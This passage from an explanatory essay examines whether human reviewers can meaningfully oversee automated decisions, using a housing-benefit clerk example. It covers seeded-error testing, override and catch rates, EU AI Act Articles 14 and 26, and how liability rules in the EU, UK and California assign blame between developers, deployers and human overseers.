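Sterz and colleagues observe that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. This is a problem for an organisation that blames its overseer. If the housing office says that the clerk is responsible for the wrongful rejection, it implies that she had the power, knowledge and attention to prevent it, and it should be able to show how it gave her these in 72 seconds. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying their definition in law, because responsibility means different things in different legal fields, but the argument would still be useful at a disciplinary hearing.

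Employers can influence all four conditions. If the clerk has to justify her decisions, she may read files more carefully. But if she has to write a report only when she overrules the software, she may confirm a recommendation she doubts to avoid the paperwork. Her intentions may also conflict if she has two duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating job may encourage better intentions, though designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from taking it.

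The conditions are more useful for designing an oversight role than for proving that it works. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave a lot to judgment. Sterz and colleagues see this as a strength because different systems need different amounts of oversight. But an overseer can appear to meet every condition and still miss most errors, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did when the suggested grade was wrong.

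### Tracking and tracing

An older account covers the whole system, including the organisation around it, rather than just the overseer. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful control over an automated system if it meets two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

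A housing office wants to support people whose income is below a certain limit. If its software misreads an applicant's payslip, its recommendation no longer responds to the applicant's actual income, so tracking fails. A clerk could restore tracking by noticing the mistake, but software that reads payslips more accurately would also restore it without human review. The need for tracking is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer adding a person.

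Responsibility is hard to trace to the clerk because nobody has told her how often the software misreads payslips. The developer may know the error rate but not that the office allows 72 seconds for each file. The manager who bought the software knows about the time limit but may never have asked about errors. If none of them understands enough to answer for the result, tracing fails even though the clerk's name is on every decision. The office could fix this without changing the clerk's job by making a manager learn the error rate and take responsibility for using the software at this pace. That would improve tracing, but it wouldn't make reviewers any better at finding mistakes, and the applicant would still need someone to correct his recorded income.

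### Evidence an outsider could ask for

Organisations often have little evidence of this kind. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, teams preparing for the EU AI Act tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is sufficient documentation of human oversight. A chart shows who is supposed to review decisions, but a journalist, auditor or applicant's lawyer could ask for much more evidence.

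| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Time per case** | Whether the reviewer could have read the file | An average hides how she divided her time |
| **Information shown** | Whether she could have seen the mistake | The crucial fact may be there but hard to find |
| **Authority to refuse** | Whether her refusal changes the outcome | A refusal may only send the file back to the queue |
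| **Consequences of refusing** | Whether she can afford to disagree | Managers may apply pressure without writing it down |
| **Override rate** | How often she changes the result | Good and bad reviewers can have the same rate |
| **Catch rate** | What share of the mistakes she finds | Someone has to know the right answers |

The clerk may be working sensibly even if she averages 72 seconds per file. If she spends ten seconds on each of 300 simple files, she has more than four minutes for each of the other 100. An outsider should ask how long she spends on different kinds of file, especially the rejections. If every file takes about the same time, she is probably not giving the difficult ones extra attention.

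An outsider could find out what happens to reviewers who refuse to follow the software by comparing the appraisals and pay of those who often overrule it with those of reviewers who seldom do. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth can make a similar comparison using records the court ordered the company to hand over. An applicant who isn't suing is unlikely to see such records, but a regulator or trade union might.

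### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is probably the easiest of these figures to collect, because the software can count how often a reviewer changes its output, but on its own it is very weak evidence of whether oversight works. If 2% of the software's 400 daily recommendations are wrong and a clerk corrects all eight, her override rate is 2%. If 10% are wrong and she corrects only a fifth of them, her rate is still 2%, but 32 wrong decisions go out every day.

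A third clerk could produce the same figure by picking eight files a day at random and rejecting their recommendations. If 2% of the recommendations were wrong, she would catch a mistake about once a week and overturn almost eight correct recommendations a day.

Setting a minimum override rate would make performative oversight worse. A clerk required to overrule 2% of recommendations could most easily meet that target by rejecting a few at random. Sterz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

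Sudden changes in the rate are more informative. If it falls from 2% to 0.2% in the week a manager doubles the number of files, the clerk has probably stopped reading them properly. If it falls after a software update, the software may have improved. Differences between groups of applicants can also be informative, and Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities.

A high catch rate can mislead too if the software is bad enough. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

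The reviewers may have done well even though the result was terrible. If 93% of the accusations they started with were also wrong, and they upheld all the true ones, they would have had to throw out about 94% of the false ones to bring the share of errors down to 44%. This is only an illustration, because the cases people reviewed may have differed from those the software handled alone. But it shows why an outsider needs to know both how many errors reviewers catch and how many decisions are still wrong after review.

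### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate with a *seeded-error test*, in which it plants known mistakes among a reviewer's ordinary work. The housing office could take old applications whose correct outcome is certain, change the names, alter the income the software recorded, and put the applications in the clerk's queue. It would have to remove them before they affected anyone's benefits. Anthropic used the same method in its experiment with dangerous commands, planting one command for each tester.

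If the office plants 50 errors and the clerk catches 12, her measured catch rate is 24%. Chance affects which errors she notices, so her true rate could be higher or lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to refute a claim that she catches most mistakes.

A test with 50 planted errors is too small for finer comparisons. If one clerk caught 12 and a colleague caught 18, the difference could easily be luck, and the office should not promote one and discipline the other on that evidence. With 200 planted errors and the same 24% catch rate, the interval for the first clerk would narrow to between 19% and 30%. An office with several clerks could pool their results to better estimate how well its review works overall, without ranking individuals.

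The test also lets the office use the override rate to estimate how many mistakes are getting through, without rechecking every file. If the clerk correctly overrules eight real recommendations a day and catches about 24% of errors, the software is probably making about 33 mistakes a day (8 ÷ 0.24). The ends of the interval give a range of about 21 to 56. These estimates assume that the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

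The office should also include files on which the software is right, because a clerk who rejects every recommendation would catch all 50 errors. The earlier calculations about the housing software showed that a reviewer who wrongly changes even a small share of correct recommendations can do more harm than good. Reports should therefore give both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

An organisation can inflate its score by planting absurd errors, such as an income of minus £4,000, or by choosing its best reviewers and giving them half the usual workload. It can also tell staff when the test will happen, or repeat the test until the result looks good and publish only that result. Reviewers can also inflate the score if they learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps by their old dates.

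Even an honest tester can plant errors too close together. If the office plants all 50 in one day, at least one file in eight will be wrong, and the clerk may suspect a test. People also seem to find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting one a day for ten weeks would give a more realistic result. Ideally, someone outside the office would choose the errors and the dates, and the office would have to publish the result whatever it was.

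Some decisions are matters of judgment rather than fact, so the office can't test the clerk by planting a known error. Two experienced caseworkers might disagree, for example, about whether a family's circumstances justify an exception. For those decisions, the office could have several people assess the same file independently and see how often the clerk departs from a clear majority. Agreement with the majority is weaker evidence than a catch rate because the majority can share a bias.

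### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 1, amended text of July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The amount of oversight should depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

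The developer (which the act calls the provider) must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
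- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so the check may be missing where a false match could do the most harm.

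The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them. The housing office would therefore have to choose a suitable clerk and support her, while the developer would have to give her software that she can understand and overrule.

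These provisions quite closely match some of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. Being able to reverse an output gives an overseer causal power, and requiring her to understand the system improves her epistemic access. Article 14 barely addresses her intentions, and Sterz and colleagues note that it mentions the system's output but not its input. The clerk could interpret "reject" perfectly and still not know that the software had read the wrong line of a payslip.

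None of this applies yet. The rules for Annex III of the act, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so the new date would probably apply to the housing software. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery.

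The delay gives organisations time to test their reviewers, but it also means an applicant who loses his flat before December 2027 can't rely on Article 14. He may still have rights under data protection law, which restricts decisions made without meaningful human intervention.

### Why compliance will be hard to test

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires deployers to measure that share. A developer could give overseers a paragraph about automation bias and argue that this met its duty to enable them to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will do this. They argue that it would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a court should consider whether the measures worked. They also think Article 26 plausibly extends the duty to deployers, although it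 doesn't mention automation bias.

A court would find it difficult to decide whether the measures worked, because one mistaken decision rarely proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect re-enacting a review process as an experiment after something has gone wrong would usually cost too much and take too long. They think courts will have to rely on experts, who could examine the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If the logs showed that the clerk confirmed forty rejections in two minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that she had not read them. But the deployer may delete its logs after six months, possibly before the applicant has found a lawyer.

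Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example to show why the right decision can be hard to establish. A developer promises that its software will select applicants from each group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software chooses three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which falls short of the developer's standard. An overseer might still consider the result fair, because the groups are tiny and choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal. A judge would find it hard to tell whether the overseer had thought about this carefully or simply trusted the software. European discrimination law might also apply a different test from the developer's.

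Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the emphasis on automation bias could lead developers to protect themselves by encouraging overseers to disagree with the system too often. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and people whose applications had been correct.

Lawmakers can write more specific rules when they know the system well. Crootof and colleagues describe American regulations for equipment that automatically stops trains to prevent accidents. Its designers must account for operators' imperfect memory and limited ability to process information, and must keep operators aware of what is happening. An inspector can check a driver's display against these requirements more easily than against a general duty to make oversight effective. However, such regulation is expensive, and no single detailed rule would suit everything the AI Act covers, from exam marking to border control.

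### Guidance from the data protection supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published a checklist in May recommending that organisations define and document their oversight and support it with training and technical safeguards (EDPS, 2026). High-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight that still protects people when something fails, while lighter checks may be enough for low-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the checklist is for EU institutions but could help other organisations assess whether their oversight works.

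The EDPS's 2025 paper was more specific about the overseer's position. As Fox Rothschild (2025), another law firm, summarises it, operators should be able to override decisions when necessary and act independently "without fear of repercussions". They also need all the information required to evaluate a decision, in an easy-to-use interface. By this standard, an employer that questions staff whenever they depart from a forecast has a problem, even if its written policy lets them do so freely.

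Documentation gives outsiders something to check, but it is also the easiest part of the advice to follow for show. The housing office could write an excellent oversight policy in a week and still leave the clerk with only 72 seconds per file. A regulator who reads the policy should also spend an afternoon watching the clerk work.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green doubts that people can reliably oversee algorithms. He proposes that before a government agency uses one, it write a report that justifies using the algorithm at all and gives evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve it.

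To justify using the algorithm, the agency would first have to show that no absolute ban, or "red line", applies to it. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Checking whether an income falls below a fixed limit needs little discretion, so a well-tested and transparent program could do most of the checking. Deciding whether a family in difficulty deserves an exception needs a lot of discretion, and if the software is also unreliable, Green would leave the decision entirely to people. In mixed cases, people would continue to decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

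If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test them together. Green suggests first testing members of the public on a simulated task, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who will do the job. The agency would adopt the system only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and that staff could oversee it as expected. It would keep monitoring both the staff and the software afterwards, because people may change how they use an algorithm over time.

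For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and explain how they responded, as they already do when making regulations.

The proposal would also change whom people blame. If an agency's leaders had to sign a statement that 72 seconds was enough, they could not easily blame a wrongful rejection on the clerk's carelessness. Green thinks operators should still bear some responsibility, but how much should depend on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch the error.

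A basic test need not be expensive. Reviewing 50 planted errors at 72 seconds each would take the clerk one hour. Preparing realistic files and arranging independent supervision would take longer, perhaps several weeks of work. That is a modest expense for a city that makes 400 decisions a day, but it could be a serious burden for a small charity with one caseworker. Green would apply the requirement only above a certain level of risk. Testing in advance should also be cheaper than reconstructing the clerk's working conditions during a lawsuit.

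Delay is a stronger objection because it can harm the people the tests are meant to protect. Suppose caseworkers make 15 mistakes in 400 decisions a day, and the software with a clerk would make only eight. Waiting 60 working days for approval would then allow 420 avoidable mistakes. But if the software and clerk would make 18, as in the earlier example, the same wait would prevent 180. Nobody knows before the test which is true, so the case for waiting depends on how likely the system is to make things worse and how serious its mistakes would be. The office could reduce the harm from waiting by running the software alongside its caseworkers for a few weeks without letting it affect any decisions.

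Evidence that a reviewer catches mistakes can also go out of date. A developer may update its software several times a year, and a reviewer who caught most of the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's. Repeating the full approval process after every update would be impractical, and an agency might put off useful improvements to avoid it. The agency could instead plant a few errors every week to check whether the reviewer still catches them, and repeat the full process only after major changes or a clear fall in the reviewer's catch rate.

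## Laws that put liability back on organisations

A test with planted errors can show that a reviewer had little chance of catching a mistake, but liability law determines who pays for it. Much depends on whether an organisation can still protect itself by blaming the person supervising its system. Under new EU rules, a developer mostly won't be able to do this if its system injures someone. Before a self-driving car goes on the road in Britain, the law will make a company responsible for how it drives. California no longer lets companies defend themselves by blaming the machine, though they may still blame the person supervising it.

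### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It imposes *strict liability*, so a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The directive covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or the system's own learning later changes them enough to count as new.

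Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and many have been slow. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated), only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August 2026. The German parliament passed its version in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has passed such a law, so an Austrian injured by a new AI product may have a weaker claim than a German.

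A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts will consider what the public at large can expect, how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. The directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, add that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration, and that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer will therefore find it hard to argue that its system was safe because the instructions told someone to check every output.

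The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the company doesn't. The court will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Article 14 of the AI Act might count as such a rule once it applies. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

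Article 13 is the most relevant to human supervisors. If a defective product and a third party's act or omission together cause damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. A reviewer who wrongly approved the system's output would normally be a third party, so blaming her would not reduce what the developer owes. Article 15 bars contracts and national law from limiting or excluding this liability. The $100 minimum caps in chatbot terms therefore could not limit a claim that the directive covers.

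### Losses and companies outside the directive

The directive does not cover many of the losses that AI systems cause. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. The man who lost his flat after the housing software misread his income would probably get nothing. If the loss made him clinically depressed, he could try to claim for the depression, but would have to show that the software was unsafe and not just inaccurate. The customer who lost $30,000 by following bad tax advice would have no claim under the directive either.

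AI agents that handle money create a similar gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The directive won't change this, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

It is also unclear how the directive applies to a chatbot's advice. The directive treats software as a product but not information, so the publisher of an e-book that recommends a dangerous dose is not strictly liable for its contents. Courts will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's answer as information or as part of the software that produced it. OpenAI could argue that a user who followed dangerous medical advice was harmed by information, and the user could reply that a system that gives such advice is defective.

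The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and other companies in the supply chain. An organisation that only deploys an AI system is not liable under it unless, for example, it puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it. Any claim against the housing office would have to rely on other laws.

### Who pays for a wrong dose

Suppose a hospital buys a new AI system in 2028 that recommends doses of medicine. The system misses a decimal point in a patient's record and recommends 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg. A hospital pharmacist, who has to review 300 recommendations in a shift, approves the dose. The patient survives but has €100,000 in medical costs and lost income. (The case is invented.)

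In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The pharmacist is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the approval and a tenfold overdose looks obvious in hindsight. If a court finds her careless, the hospital will usually have to pay, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The approval doesn't save the hospital money, but it may help it treat the overdose as one employee's lapse and leave her workload unchanged. The approval is more useful to the developer, which can argue that it tested the system carefully and that a competent pharmacist should have caught the mistake.

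Under the directive, the patient can claim against the developer without showing that anyone was careless. The claim depends on whether the system was defective.

| What the court finds | Negligence | Product liability under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| **System defective, developer careful, pharmacist careless** | Hospital pays €100,000 | Developer pays €100,000 and may be able to recover part of it from the hospital |
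| **System defective, but developer, hospital and pharmacist all careful** | Nobody pays | Developer pays €100,000 |
| **System not defective, pharmacist careless** | Hospital pays €100,000 | Nobody pays |
| **System defective, pharmacist careless, patient 20% responsible** | Hospital pays €80,000 in many countries | Developer may pay only €80,000 |

The second row matters most for oversight. If the screen was so cluttered that most pharmacists would have missed the wrong dose, a negligence claim against the pharmacist could fail. If the developer had met the usual standards of care, a claim against it could fail too, and the patient would then bear the whole loss. The directive moves that loss to the developer. In the third row, the patient can still sue the hospital for negligence, because the directive leaves other claims intact.

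The developer's one remaining way to bring the pharmacist into the case is to argue that it sold a tool for trained professionals, and that the public is entitled to expect safety only from the tool and the pharmacist together. This argument would be reasonable if pharmacists nearly always caught such mistakes, but weak if the developer knew how quickly they had to work, since their inattention would then be foreseeable.

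The directive gives less protection to users whom a company has told to check its product than to people harmed by someone else's mistake in checking it. If the patient had used the system at home and ignored an instruction to compare the dose with the label, the court could have reduced or refused her compensation because of her own fault.

### The user-in-charge in Britain

The Product Liability Directive covers compensation. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors also had to decide whom to charge with a crime, and they charged only the safety driver. By contrast, the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires every car that the government authorises as self-driving to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is responsible for how the car drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The entity could be the manufacturer,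 and a public register will identify it. If a car can travel with no one ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the car.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in a car is the *user-in-charge* if the car's self-driving feature is engaged and she is in a position to take control but has not done so. Under section 47, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, with some exceptions. If the car ran a red light, the company could not normally shift criminal liability to her for failing to stop it.

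This protection covers criminal offences, not claims for compensation. An earlier law from 2018 requires insurers to compensate victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. A victim can therefore be paid without first proving whether the person or the software was at fault.

The immunity depends on the car driving safely without supervision. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the required standard as safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The authorisation must also specify how the driver switches the feature on and off. A company could not get authorisation for a car that is safe only under constant supervision, so Tesla drivers using Autopilot would remain fully responsible for their driving.

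Handoffs may still cause disputes. Once the user-in-charge takes the wheel, she no longer counts as one, and if the car crashes two seconds later, it could be unclear whether she or the car caused it. The pilots of flight 447 and the Tesla drivers whose Autosteer had just switched off faced the same difficulty.

The act also restricts the marketing of "automated and other vehicles", according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Because the restrictions cover cars that aren't self-driving, they could discourage companies from using names that suggest a system can drive unsupervised when it needs constant supervision.

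None of this helps drivers until the government authorises cars under the act. The section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the act became law, and the principles for judging whether a car is safe enough were still a draft in September 2026. The transport association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In *2027 will be the UK's year of the self-driving car*, McNamara (2026) expects rapid growth soon, but also predicts a flood of "L2++" cars in Europe. L2++ is an industry label for advanced Level 2 systems, whose drivers would not have the immunity.

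### California's ban on blaming the machine

A company can also try to escape blame by saying that nobody was in control. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, rules out this defence in civil cases. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule isn't limited to physical injury.

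The law was partly a precaution. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant had yet succeeded with this defence. It gave the example of Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Supporters wanted to settle the matter before companies spent years developing the defence in court.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had contributed to harm. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to a later legislative analysis, *AB 316*. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, and can present evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity".

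That last exception leaves the human supervisor exposed to blame. If the patient's overdose had happened in California, the developer could not have argued that its system acted by itself, but it could still have told the jury that the pharmacist should have noticed. It might even have relied more on blaming the pharmacist because the first defence was unavailable. The law therefore does little to stop a company from using a person as a moral crumple zone.

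It also leaves the claimant with the usual burden of proof. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, called it a small step and pointed out that it would not make a case easier to prove. An injured Californian may therefore still need internal documents to show that a developer was careless.

### Sharing liability in proportion

Strict liability suits cases in which a defective product clearly contributed to an injury. It is harder to apply after a long exchange between a person and an AI system, when no one can tell which answer led to the harm. For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues suggest following the British asbestos rulings, which divided liability among employers in proportion to the exposure each had caused, so that the operator does not bear the whole loss. They would make an exception for operators who are provably malicious or seriously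 negligent, but even then they think the designers should remain responsible for building in checks and fail-safes.

Dividing liability this way requires measuring each party's contribution. A court can count the years a worker spent with each employer, but the number of answers a pharmacist gave to an AI system would be a poor measure of her influence, because one answer might have changed the dose and thirty others made no difference. A fairer measure might be how much each party could have done to prevent the harm. The developer could have improved how the system read decimal points, the hospital could have allowed more time, and the pharmacist could have read the dose again.

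Suppose a court assigned 50% of the patient's €100,000 loss to the developer, 40% to the hospital and 10% to the pharmacist. If each paid only its own share, naming the pharmacist would reduce what the developer and hospital owed by only €10,000. But if the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient would receive at most €50,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the hospital. The British Parliament faced this problem after the House of Lords adopted the proportionate approach in 2006, and within months it passed a law that let mesothelioma victims recover full compensation from any one responsible employer.

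Proportionate liability protects operators by spreading the blame, but it can leave victims without full compensation. A court could reduce this problem by making the companies jointly liable for the whole loss and dividing it between them afterwards, so that the victim would not bear the risk of one of them being unable to pay.

### Careless operators and users

Making a company compensate a victim doesn't prevent a court from also finding the operator at fault, or the operator's employer from disciplining her. Vasquez was at fault when she looked away from the road, and a pharmacist who approved doses without looking at them would be at fault even if the system was defective. The directive leaves national rules on contribution in place, so a developer that has paid the patient may be able to recover some of the money from others. The patient does not have to wait for the companies to settle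 that dispute.

A more difficult objection is that people may take less care if someone else is liable for their mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity from liability discourages careful planning. It was referring to companies, but the same reasoning applies to a user-in-charge who knows she won't be prosecuted. She still has a strong reason to care how the car drives, because she is inside it, but a paid reviewer may care less about a stranger's application or prescription.

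It makes sense to leave people responsible for precautions they can realistically take. The directive partly does this by letting courts reduce the compensation of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Installing an update takes a few minutes, but spotting one plausible wrong answer among hundreds may be beyond most people, and threatening them with liability will not make them much better at it. The threat could also lead reviewers to reject too many correct recommendations to protect themselves.

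### What developers can foresee and afford

AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers could predict, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) noted. The directive treats such behaviour differently from unforeseeable use. A developer is responsible only for the safety that people can expect in reasonably foreseeable use, so a hospital that used the dosing system to treat horses would have a weak claim. But a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, even though developers might reasonably object to paying for harm they could not prevent.

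A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. The defence should rarely help with ordinary AI errors, since developers already know that their systems sometimes misread documents and invent facts.

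Politicians still disagree over whether more liability would hold back useful products. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules to replace the withdrawn AI Liability Directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. But parts of the AI Act do not apply yet, and rules that punish a company after an accident do not necessarily compensate the injured person.

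Strict liability could discourage developers from selling useful products. Suppose the dosing system causes ten injuries a year but prevents fifty that pharmacists would otherwise have caused, and each injury costs €100,000. The developer would owe €1 million a year and receive nothing directly for the injuries it prevented. If it withdrew the system, forty more patients would be hurt each year. However, the system would save the hospital up to €5 million a year in compensation, so the hospital should be willing to pay a higher price that covers the developer's liability. The hospital has this incentive only if it must pay for its own mistakes. If injured patients rarely sue hospitals, strict liability for developers alone could keep a safer system off the market.

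Liability also gives the developer a reason to fix its product. If the developer could prevent all ten injuries for €300,000 a year, it would save €700,000 by doing so. But if it could successfully blame the pharmacist in eight of the ten cases, it would owe only €200,000 and would save money by leaving the fault in place.

Small developers may find the costs harder to absorb. Januschewsky, who builds software with Anthropic's coding agent and plans to start testing an app with other users in December, argues that the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. The directive offers them limited relief. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A small company that supplies software for another manufacturer's product can also agree with that manufacturer that it won't have to reimburse any compensation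 the manufacturer pays, but the injured person can still claim from either company. The rules have not started to apply, so there is no evidence yet of how many products they will delay.

### Blaming AI to excuse ourselves

Moving responsibility from operators to developers could go too far in another way. In March 2026 the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt coined the term "us-washing" for the habit of condemning AI to make ourselves look better. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, he compares this to scapegoating, in which a community loads its faults onto an animal and feels purified. His example is a notice he saw behind the counter at a railway station, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who had already reduced human warmth to a routine should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that offer sympathy. He also criticises consumers, because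 they too treat other people as means of satisfying their desires.

Harcourt is writing about values rather than compensation, and a court cannot decide which company should pay for an overdose by pointing to a shared tendency to treat people as machines. If everyone is to blame, a company can avoid responsibility as easily as it can by blaming one employee. But his argument is a useful warning to deployers. The housing office might respond to the wrongful rejection by blaming the software instead of the clerk and demanding that the developer fix it. The developer should fix it, but better software would not excuse the office's choice to give the clerk 72 seconds for each family.
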